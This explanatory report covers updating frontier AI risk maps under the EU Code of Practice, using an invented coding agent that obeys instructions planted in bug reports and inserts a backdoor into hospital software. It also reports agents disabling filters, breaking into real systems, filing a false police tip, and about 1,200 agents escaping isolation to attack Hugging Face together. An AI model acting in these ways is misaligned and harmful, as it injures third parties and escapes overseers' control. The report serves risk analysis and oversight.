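# Keeping a Frontier AI Risk Map Current and Deciding Which Scenarios to Exclude

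## What a frontier AI risk map contains and why it goes out of date

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It can write software, answer chemistry questions, draft contracts and do many other tasks. Some of these abilities could help a person cause serious damage, and some could cause damage without anyone intending harm. Developers therefore keep a risk map, which is an account of how their models could contribute to severe harm. For each risk, the map records its source, the scenario (the chain of events that could end in harm), and the assumptions behind the developer's judgment of how likely and how severe that harm would be.

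A framework is a different document, the published policy in which a developer explains how it finds, assesses and limits severe risks. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, compared the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them contained capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger protection. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind's framework covered five areas, including the manipulation of people, and models whose aims differ from what their developers intended. Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Unless the two companies' models differ a good deal, either Google DeepMind was watching for risks it didn't need to or Meta had left something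 out. Some companies have revised their frameworks since December 2025.

### Where the map fits in risk management

Engineers usually manage dangerous technology in five stages, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies to frontier models. In planning, an organisation decides which system it is assessing, who will use it and how much risk it will accept. In identification, it finds and describes the risks. In analysis, specialists estimate how likely and how severe each risk is. In evaluation, the organisation compares those estimates with the limit it set in planning, and in mitigation it reduces any risk that exceeds the limit. Monitoring and review continue throughout all five stages.

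Analysts produce most of the risk map during the identification stage, though they add to it afterwards. Every later stage works from the map, so if a risk is missing from it, nobody will estimate that risk's likelihood or, except by luck, build a safeguard against it.

The vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which adopts ISO 31073 unchanged, defines a risk source as an "element which alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk". An event is an "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances", and a consequence is the "outcome of an event affecting objectives". A note adds that something expected that doesn't happen also counts as an event, so an alarm that fails to sound would qualify.

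In the general ISO standards, "objectives" is broad enough that it could include a company's profits. Ziosi and colleagues instead rely on a safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Developers need this narrower definition to map severe harms.

### One entry, worked through

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent, which is a frontier model with software that lets it open files, run programs and submit code changes. One customer uses it to maintain a free software library that hospitals build into their patient-record systems. The agent reads bug reports, which anyone on the internet can file. An entry in the developer's risk map might look like this (all details and numbers are invented).

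| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope and version | Coding agent at work on the library; version 1; method: a brainstorming session with outside security specialists |
| Risk sources | The agent can write well-hidden malicious code. It sometimes obeys instructions in text that it reads. It can submit changes to the library. |
| Scenario | An attacker hides instructions in a bug report. The agent obeys and adds a backdoor, a secret way into the software. The human reviewer misses it, and the next release carries it to hospitals. |
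| Harm | The attacker shuts down record systems. Patients come to harm because doctors cannot see their records. |
| Safeguards | A filter scans bug reports for hidden instructions. A person approves every change. |
| Assumptions | Attackers send 10 such reports a year. With the filter on, the agent obeys 1 in 250. The reviewer misses 1 backdoor in 20. |

A team could arrive at this entry by starting from the agent and asking a fixed series of "what if" questions, or by starting from the hospital without its records and working backwards through possible causes. Both are old techniques developed for bounded and fairly predictable machines, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that they are harder to apply to general-purpose systems.

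The assumptions yield a rough estimate of how often a backdoor reaches a release:

10 × 1/250 × 1/20 = 0.002 a year, or about once in 500 years.

A developer might reasonably accept that risk. Now suppose the customer gets tired of approving small fixes and lets the agent's changes through unread. The last factor becomes 1, and the estimate rises to 0.04 a year, or once in 25 years. If attackers then notice and send 100 reports a year, the estimate rises to 0.4, or once in two and a half years. The model stays the same throughout, and the developer may not hear that the customer has stopped reviewing changes, because that happens inside the customer's organization.

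The multiplication also assumes something the table does not list, which is that 1 in 20 is the reviewer's miss rate for backdoors written by this agent. If the team measured that rate on ordinary human-made bugs, a successor model that hides its backdoors better would make the figure wrong, even if the reviewer's habits stayed the same.

Each entry in the risk map needs a separate line for its assumptions. Someone who opens the entry a year later and finds only "once in 500 years" cannot tell whether the figure still holds. Ziosi and colleagues hold that a risk register (the standard term for such a record) should document its scope, assumptions, methods and every versioned change, so that others can trace and audit it. The ISO vocabulary also notes that safeguards do not always have the intended or assumed effect.

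### Capability, propensity and affordance

The risk sources in the table include capabilities, propensities and affordances. A capability is something a model can do, in this case write a backdoor that a competent reviewer could overlook. A propensity is something a model tends to do, which for this agent includes following instructions that strangers leave in a bug report. An affordance is something the model's tools, access and setting allow it to do. This agent is allowed to submit changes to a library that hospitals depend on, and in the later version of the story nobody reads them first. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, voluntary guidance for makers of the most advanced models, sorts risk sources similarly and lists the level of human oversight alongside access to tools.

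The scenario needs all of them together, which is why the words "in combination" in the ISO definition matter. Without the capability, the agent writes a clumsy backdoor and the reviewer catches it. Without a tendency to obey planted text, the agent never starts on the backdoor. Without permission to submit changes, it can write the malicious code but can't submit it.

Capabilities, propensities and affordances also change at different times and because of different people. Capabilities change mainly when the developer trains a new model, although users sometimes find better ways to draw out what an old one could already do. Propensities can shift as a side effect of training for another purpose. An affordance can change whenever a customer alters a setting. Yet Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities, and address affordances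 and the context of use less systematically. That gap would matter for the coding agent, because the twentyfold rise from 0.002 to 0.04 came from an affordance alone.

### Two errors and the price of avoiding them

A developer can go wrong by keeping a risk map whose assumptions no longer hold. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. Analysts had assessed biological risk by considering what a model learns in training. Then models became able to take in very long documents, so a user could make a model more helpful by giving it material during the conversation. A developer who had relied on keeping dangerous papers out of the training data would then have had much less protection, even though the safeguard still worked as designed.

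The other error is to leave out a scenario that then happens. Suppose someone at the brainstorming session suggested that the agent might switch off the filter if it got in the way of finishing a job, and the team dismissed this as implausible. If the agent later does it, no one will be watching for it and no safeguard will be in place to stop it.

A team can check a failed assumption if someone wrote it down. There is usually no record of a discarded scenario unless the team noted both the idea and its reason for dropping it. The two errors can also overlap, because the reason for excluding a scenario can be an assumption that later fails. For example, a team may have had good reason to exclude a scenario because "the agent could not find the filter's controls", but a new model may be able to find them.

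Putting every scenario on the map and watching all of them would take a lot of labour. The European Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate for designing, running and analysing the tests for most risks. At that rate, a single team working through 60 scenarios one at a time would need 1,200 working days, or nearly five years, and the models would have changed several times before it finished. The real figure would be lower because teams can work in parallel and one test can serve several scenarios. But specialists in fields such as virology or industrial control systems are scarce, and a month spent on a scenario that never matters leaves them less time for one that might.

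Campos and colleagues advise developers to prioritize the most severe and most probable scenarios. This seems right, but it requires developers to estimate probabilities before they have done the analysis that would supply them. If they underestimate a scenario's probability at this stage, they may never do the analysis that would correct the estimate.

### Why the map ages faster than one for an aircraft or a reactor

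Aviation and nuclear power face the same two errors, and their risk maps also go out of date. Their task is easier, partly because an aircraft or a reactor has a single purpose. According to Campos and colleagues, US aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one in a billion flight hours. This rule makes sense because engineers can count flight hours, and one hour is much like another. A frontier model has no obvious equivalent unit, since it may correct a spreadsheet in one conversation and discuss pathogens in the next. Other companies also adapt frontier models and build them into their own products, so the developer's list of uses is never complete. Many harms appear only once a model is part of such a product. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

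Frontier AI also has a shorter operating history than older industries. Airlines have flown jets and utilities have run nuclear power stations since the 1950s, while the first frontier safety framework dates from September 2023. Engineers in those industries know from long use how often a valve sticks or a warning light fails, but many safeguards for AI models are recent and some have no sustained record in real conditions. In a real map, a figure like the invented 1 in 250 for the coding agent's filter would probably come from a few weeks of tests by people imitating attackers. Public records of AI incidents are of limited help. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many of the databases depend on voluntary reports, which favour events that drew attention over the most likely or the worst ones.

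A risk map also goes out of date because models improve quickly. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the figure at 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. (A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth.) For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, the figure was at least 16 hours. These are mostly software tasks under test conditions, and success half the time is not reliability, so the figures do not transfer directly to a working coding agent. Even so, a developer who had assumed in the autumn of 2025 that its agent would handle only jobs of an hour or two, short enough for a person to follow each step, would have had reason to doubt this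 by spring. METR added in May that its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so a developer whose risk map now says "the agent cannot complete a week's work unaided" will need another way to check that claim.

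## What a review of the risk map has to establish

A review has to establish whether the risk map is complete, meaning that it contains every scenario that belongs on it, whether its entries are correct today, whether the developer's processes are adequate for the models it now makes, and whether its staff follow those processes. Completeness needs its own check because every entry on the map could be true while other scenarios are missing. The review also has to cover the processes and whether staff follow them, because a map could be good by luck, for example if staff skipped the tests they had promised and the model turned out to be harmless anyway.

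### Passing on one question and failing on another

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company's framework groups risks under misuse by people, automated AI research and misalignment (a model with the wrong aims), and that some risks fit none of these. For example, a person might misuse a model that is also scheming, or a model might do great damage by mistake. Google DeepMind had discussed mistakes in another paper, but its framework didn't cover them. A risk map can therefore be incomplete even if every entry in it is correct.

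Misalignment was on the map, but the reviewers doubted the reasoning about it. Google DeepMind held that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples, neither of which involved concealment. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the threshold for severe harm, but the damage from the CrowdStrike update was well above it, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that ordinary oversight always works.

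The adequacy of a review process is also separate from a developer's adherence to it. Suppose a developer's framework calls for a full review every January, and its staff complete it on time. If the company now releases a model every two months, five of its six models each year go on sale without a review, so the process is inadequate despite full adherence. Suppose a rival promises a test before every release, which would be adequate, but one team skips it to meet a launch date. If the test would have found nothing, the rival's risk map is still correct, and an auditor who looks only at the map won't learn that the company broke its promise.

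### What the EU Code requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is relevant to all four questions. Developers can sign the Code or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which is a strong reason to sign. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's duties for new general-purpose models start on 2 August 2025 and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

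The framework covers all of a company's models, while a model report usually covers one. Most of the risk map ends up in the model report, which the developer gives to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for these models, by the time the model goes on sale.

Measure 1.3 deals with the framework. The developer must assess it every 12 months, or sooner if there are "reasonable grounds" to believe that its adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". The Code gives three examples of such grounds:

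- The company is about to change how it develops models, in a way that could foreseeably make a risk unacceptable.
- A serious incident or near miss, with its own model or a similar one, probably means that a risk is unacceptable already.
- The risks themselves have changed or are likely to, for instance because a safeguard has weakened.

To assess adequacy, the developer judges whether its processes and safeguards suit the risks of its models, given how it builds, sells and uses them now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. A company that plans to let its agents work alone for a week by next summer therefore has to judge now whether its tests would work on such an agent. To assess adherence, the developer lists each time it broke its own framework since the last assessment and explains why. It also works out which measures it still needs. If the past breaches or the missing measures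 suggest future breaches, it writes a plan to prevent them.

The assessment under Measure 1.3 has no separate heading for completeness, though a careful assessor could raise a missing scenario under adequacy, since the method for finding risks is one of the processes assessed. The Code mostly deals with gaps by requiring developers to repeat the search for risks (Measure 2.1) whenever they carry out a full risk assessment. They must start from a fixed list of four risks and add others, using what they have learned from incidents, near misses and the AI Office. If nothing triggers a full assessment, Measure 1.3 doesn't expressly require anyone to look for what is missing from the map.

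The rules for model reports cover correctness. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable, and to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.6, it must update the report once it has reasonable grounds to believe the justification has been materially undermined. The clearest ground is that one of the stated conditions has been met. The Code also names material changes in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, or in how people use the model or build it into products; serious incidents and near misses; and developments that cast doubt on the earlier assessment, such as evidence that its test results don't carry over to real use.

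Measure 7.5, "Material changes to the systemic risk landscape", requires a developer to tell the AI Office how its own model changes the wider conditions for managing risk. For example, a new design may use computing power far more efficiently, or people may find the model's written reasoning harder to follow. The measure does not require the developer to monitor the outside world, although its title might suggest otherwise. Other companies could benefit from these reports, because their own search for risks must take account of whatever the AI Office communicates. The Office receives much of this information in confidence, so it is unclear how much it will pass on.

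### "Reasonable grounds" and "materially undermined"

The Code's glossary defines "near miss" and "confirmed", but not "reasonable grounds" or "materially". The coding agent from the worked entry above can help test the two undefined terms. The original estimate was 0.002 backdoors a year, based on 10 attacks a year, an agent that obeys 1 in 250 of them and a reviewer who misses 1 in 20 of the resulting backdoors. Suppose the developer will accept 0.01 a year, or one a century. The Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, so the developer decides to keep its estimate below 0.005, half the accepted rate.

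Suppose a new study finds that reviewers miss 1 backdoor in 15, which raises the estimate to about 0.0027. An assumption was wrong, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the difference, so it would be odd to call the justification materially undermined. The developer should correct the figure and carry on.

Now suppose the agent obeys 1 planted instruction in 60. The estimate is 0.0083, still under the limit of 0.01, but the safety margin is gone. The developer has to update the report even though the risk may well be within the limit, because the words "materially undermined" apply to the justification, and under Measure 7.2 the justification includes the safety margin.

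Near misses are harder. Suppose that in the first year the agent obeys a planted instruction and writes a backdoor, and the reviewer catches it. The safeguards worked in a sense, but on the developer's assumptions the agent should obey only 10 × 1/250 = 0.04 times a year, so the chance of this happening at least once in a year was about 4%. If the agent were really ten times as likely to obey, the chance would have been about 33%, roughly eight times as high. A developer who had given that worse possibility a 1 in 20 chance should now give it about 3 in 10 (treating these as the only two possibilities). That seems to meet any ordinary standard of reasonable grounds, though it is far from proof.

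The 1 in 20 is a guess. Barrett and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to weigh Google DeepMind's test results, but reported only verbal grades such as "weak confirmation" because the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

Under the Code, a near miss is a ground for a framework assessment if it is likely to indicate an unacceptable risk. The corresponding line on model reports lacks this condition, but it gives near misses only as an example of grounds for believing that the justification has weakened. A near miss that happens about as often as the report forecast is therefore probably not a reason to update, even though the line taken alone would make any near miss one.

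A forum post claiming that a certain phrase gets past the filter is weak evidence on its own, because people post such claims all the time, but the developer can test the phrase in an afternoon. If the phrase works, the developer has reasonable grounds. If the developer never tries it, saying "we had no reasonable grounds" will be unconvincing, especially as the Code's examples of monitoring include watching public forums.

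The Code's wording may work worst when a customer stops reading the coding agent's changes without telling the developer. The time for an update runs from when the developer becomes aware of the grounds for it, so a developer that knows little about how its agent is used has few updates to make. The duty to monitor models after release is meant to prevent this. For the coding agent, monitoring could include recording how long customers take to approve changes, since a customer who approves 300 lines of code in two seconds has not read them.

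### Assumption-based planning

The idea behind Measure 7.2 is older than the AI industry. In the late 1980s the US Army was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead, largely by extending current trends. Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research institute, thought trends were a poor guide in very uncertain times and proposed starting from the assumptions in the Army's existing plans. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) calls an assumption important if its failure would force significant changes to the plan, and vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. For each assumption that is both, planners choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in its vulnerability. They also look for "shaping actions" to keep the assumption true and "hedging actions" to prepare for its failure.

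In one of their examples, the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a gas platform that would cost billions of dollars. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high, which depended on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet Union to 35% of the oil and gas market. That agreement might lapse if the Soviet Union opened up to the West. Shell's planners identified several people who might lead such an opening, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. The story comes from Peter Schwartz's book on strategic planning, and people naturally remember the signposts that worked.

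Other signposts were less clear. The Army assumed that it would continue to play a primary role in keeping the world stable, and a workshop tried to find an event that would show the United Nations taking over that role. No single incident would be enough to show this, because one UN peacekeeping mission, or even several, could have other explanations. AI developers will often face a similar series of small incidents with no obvious point at which to act.

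Dewar and colleagues also say that planners can safely postpone a response if a signpost will give enough warning to carry it out, or if they can carry it out fast enough after the assumption fails. Otherwise they should consider acting now. For example, if a developer needs three months to build a better filter and its tests will give only three weeks' notice, the developer should start building before anything goes wrong.

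The method has a weakness that matters when deciding which scenarios to exclude. Its lists of assumptions grow long, and planners want to shorten them. Dewar and colleagues advise them to resist this and to involve the organisation's leaders in any decision to drop an item, because planners would naturally cut the assumptions that seem least likely to fail. They note that the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe was the kind of failure planners would have crossed off.

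There is little hard evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing could prove it in the short term, and judge it instead by whether planners find it useful. Dewar's book, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), describes how his team told a manufacturer in late 2000 that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised but agreed to look at a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished considering it.

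### Safety cases that stay up to date

Safety engineers use a related tool called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommended safety cases for frontier models but left to future research when and how developers should update them after release. The same year, other researchers proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, in which engineers connect the argument to monitoring of the system in use so they can see when a claim has lost its support and revise it.

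Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out what this might involve for a hypothetical AI assistant. Hired attackers try to get round the safeguards before release and keep trying afterwards. The developer uses the time they need to estimate how much the assistant adds to the risk of a large-scale attack by novices, and forecasts that risk one month ahead. The month represents the time the developer would need to fix a problem, so if the forecast approaches the limit, the developer can strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the risk reaches it. The forecast must also allow for a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. This is a quantitative version of RAND's rule about warning time. It still depends on assumptions that could fail, notably that the hired attackers are better than the real ones and that the model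 behaves the same way in tests as in use.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the literature on safety cases for AI alignment for leaving out what happens after release, and cites a 2008 complaint about safety cases that end up as "shelf-ware". Barrett and colleagues found the same gap in the Google DeepMind argument, which relied on the model lacking situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of its own circumstances) and certain skills involved in stealth. Some of these abilities make a product more useful, so the company's engineers are working to improve them, yet the argument did not explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

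Other developers haven't always written down their assumptions either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework half marks because it acknowledged that its safety cases would need many assumptions but didn't list them. A developer also can't finish the list before release. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which deals with systems such as drones, notes that reasons to doubt a safety argument keep turning up during audits and maintenance. It adds that most research has concentrated on the first draft of the argument.

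According to *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on machine-learning components in safety-critical systems, monitors typically report only whether a system has broken a constraint, not the new probability of failure. For the coding agent, a report of "filter below standard" would be much less useful than "the agent now obeys 1 in 56".

### A model report with three conditions

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about robots, recommends that engineers record the assumption behind each condition they monitor, the signal they watch, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible. Here is how that might look in the model report for the coding agent, which goes on sale in January. All the details are invented.

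| Assumption | Signal | The justification fails if | First response | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss 1 backdoor in 20 | Planted backdoors, every three months | They miss more than 1 in 8 | Require a second reviewer within 5 business days | Head of product |
| The agent obeys 1 planted instruction in 250 | 500 test attacks a month | It obeys more than 1 in 100 | Stop it submitting changes within 2 business days | Head of security |
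| Attackers send 10 such reports a year | Count of reports that the filter catches | They send more than 25 | Warn customers within 5 business days | Head of security |

Each threshold is the value at which the estimate reaches 0.005 if the other two figures stay the same. For the agent, 10 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 0.005.

Checking each figure only against its own threshold can miss a rise in the overall estimate. If attackers send 20 reports and the agent obeys 1 in 125, neither figure crosses its threshold, but the estimate is 20 × 1/125 × 1/20 = 0.008. The developer should therefore recalculate the estimate whenever any of the three figures changes, as well as monitoring each one separately.

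In March the agent obeys 9 of the 500 test attacks, or about 1 in 56. If the true rate were still 1 in 250, a result this bad would turn up less than once in 4,000 such tests, so that assumption almost certainly no longer holds. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100, a result this bad would turn up about once in 15 tests. The developer therefore has reasonable grounds to think that the agent has crossed the threshold, but can't be sure. The estimate is now 0.009.

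| When | What the developer must do | Who set the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2 business days | Stop the agent submitting changes to the library | The developer |
| Within 30 business days | Repeat the risk assessment and approve an updated model report | The developer; the Code has only "a reasonable amount of time" |
| Within 5 business days of that approval | Give the AI Office access to the updated report | The Code |
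| Before a materially changed model goes on sale | Finish the assessment and report for the changed model | The Code |

The 30 days are the developer's own reading of "reasonable". Much less would be difficult, given the Commission's 20 business days for testing alone.

In a full assessment under the Code, the developer must look for risks afresh, but it doesn't have to repeat work that still holds. It can keep the study of reviewers and the tests of how well the agent writes backdoors, because neither the reviewers nor the model has changed. It must redo every estimate that depends on the filter, including those in other entries. If the same filter protects an agent that handles email, the March result undermines that agent's entry too. The new report needs a version number, a date and an account of what changed and why.

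Retraining the agent to ignore planted instructions deliberately changes the model's propensities and can have side effects. If the change is material, the developer must finish the assessment and the report before releasing the new version, which can delay a repair that customers are waiting for. The Code lets the developer hand over the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and gets an interim version straight away, but the developer can't skip the assessment. Cutting off the agent's access in the meantime is much simpler.

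The developer would have less to invent if it started from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the Code. The template calls for a full assessment whenever there is a material change in the judgement that a risk is acceptable "or its underlying assumptions". It also includes lighter tests at set points, such as at each doubling of effective computing power in training and before the model gets new tools, but leaves a blank for the developer to justify those points. METR says it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

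The March result also matters for the framework, because one of the grounds in Measure 1.3 is that a safeguard has become materially less effective. The team reads through the nine failures and finds that in two of them the agent also opened a file of customer passwords. No scenario on the map involves stolen passwords, so the map was incomplete as well as out of date. The team then looks for February's results to see when the trouble began, and finds that nobody ran the test that month because the staff were busy with a launch. The developer has to record this as a breach of its own framework, give the reason, and plan how to prevent another. It also has to ask whether monthly tests would have been frequent enough even if none were missed, because a trick that gets past the filter can spread among attackers in a few days.

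## Changes in the model and in how it is used

In the invented model report, the coding agent's entry failed in March although the developer had not changed the model. Developers' own decisions can also make a risk map outdated. When they train a model further, give it a new tool or start using it internally, an assumption on the map may become false, or a scenario that nobody has written down may become possible.

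### Changes to the model and how it runs

Further training can change a model's capabilities and propensities, so old test results can't be assumed to describe the new version. OpenAI rated its security model GPT-5.6 Cyber "High" on its scale of cyber risk and the successor, GPT-6 Cyber, "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. In September 2026 Anthropic described a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so in roughly 30%. The rate fell, but Anthropic found no single root cause for the behaviour, so it is hard to predict whether the next round of training will make it more or less common.

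A model can also become more capable without further training if the developer lets it reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. This breaks the assumption that the model will get no more computation in use than it got in tests. In the coding agent's entry, the reviewer misses 1 backdoor in 20. If the agent writes 20 different backdoors, the chance that at least one would get past the reviewer is 1 − (19/20)²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent could always pick one that would get past, the estimate for the whole entry would rise from 0.002 a year to about 0.026, or once in 39 years. That is an upper limit, because no agent picks perfectly and 20 backdoors by the same author probably share weaknesses.

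Longer autonomous jobs break the assumption that a person sees the work often enough to catch a mistake in time. If an agent has a 0.1% chance in any hour of doing something outside its task, the chance over a 30-hour job is about 3%. This assumes that the hourly chance stays constant, but an agent that gets stuck after ten hours may try things it would never try in a one-hour test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which models broke into real companies' systems, and in two of them the model looked elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its intended target.

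Developers who run many agents together can no longer assume that each agent's failures stay separate. If 1,200 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of a test environment, the chance that at least one does is about 70%. If that agent can communicate with the others, it can tell them how to get out. Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Tests of a single agent would have revealed little about how the agents acted together.

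### New tools, new customers and internal use

Analysts often dismiss a scenario because the model has no way to carry it out, but a new tool can provide one. This applies to weak models as well as strong ones. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, was told to perform example tasks on random web pages. The model came across a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police, who flagged it as spam. A risk map that treats a web browser as a tool for reading would miss this scenario, because a model can also use a browser to submit forms.

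New customers may use a model for purposes and in systems that the developer has not considered. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA reported that OpenAI would extend access to all approved customers of its advanced security programme over the following weeks. An assumption that only a few security teams whose work the developer knows can use the model could therefore become false within weeks, even if the model did not change.

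A model can cause harm before it is released, or even if it never is, because the company may use it internally. Staff may connect it to data and systems that no customer could reach. At OpenAI these include the company's Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese news site IT Home (IT之家). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a scenario that belongs mainly to internal use, in which a model could manipulate how its successors are trained or the evidence that the company uses to judge their safety.

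### The triggers in developers' frameworks

Early frameworks based the timing of tests on computing power. In the first version of its framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) increased sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Such a rule is easy to check, but it doesn't account for run-time computation, new tools or new customers.

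Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, has no such multiple among its triggers. In addition to its regular risk reports, the company promises to publish an analysis of a single model in two circumstances:

- It releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public.
- It judges that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every such model. It then has 30 days to publish.

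The first trigger depends only on capability. It would not apply if Anthropic released a less capable model that was more inclined to ignore limits, or gave an existing model a new tool. The next regular report should cover the change, but that report could be months away.

Anthropic defines its threshold for automated AI research more precisely. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI capabilities progress at double the expected rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold. Once a risk report covers a model past this threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review if it has redacted so much that readers could not judge the report's conclusions.

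OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers more kinds of change. It applies to new frontier models before release, to updates with unexpectedly large gains, and to agents that substantially extend the frontier, even if only OpenAI's own staff use them. It also applies when a change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI runs automated tests first and investigates more closely if a model scores high enough. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time in September 2026, as it explained in *Path to Astra*.

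Since then, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has added a trigger for review that depends on access. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The advantage is that nobody has to decide whether the model has changed enough to need a review.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, centres on capability thresholds called critical capability levels. The company uses early-warning tests to raise an alert before a model reaches one. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, required a new risk assessment for updated models with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as quoted in the summary *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*. Version 3.0 also required safety case reviews before large-scale internal use of models at certain levels (SiliconANGLE,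 2025). Version 3.1 added "tracked" capability levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes these as an improvement but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

That objection also applies to Anthropic and OpenAI. Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" can cover changes that a compute rule would miss, but the people who interpret them work for a company that wants to launch a product. Developers could reduce the problem by adding triggers that need no interpretation, such as every new tool that can alter outside systems, or every tenfold increase in users. The Code of Practice has a similar provision, which calls for lighter tests at trigger points that developers choose. Its examples include training compute, run-time compute, user access and affordances.

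### When a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer"

Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets a developer that releases a slightly altered model avoid repeating some of its work. For each risk, the developer may compare the new model with an older "safe reference model". If the new model is "similarly safe or safer", the developer can skip the independent external evaluation that the Code would otherwise require.

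The older model must have completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must also know the older model well enough to make the comparison, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for that risk.
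2. The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen.

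Suppose the developer of the coding agent prepares version 2. Customers now use the agent on thousands of software libraries, and version 2 adds a messaging tool so that agents working on different libraries can warn one another about changes. Both versions get the same scores on every benchmark, and both obey 1 in 250 of the malicious instructions that testers plant in bug reports.

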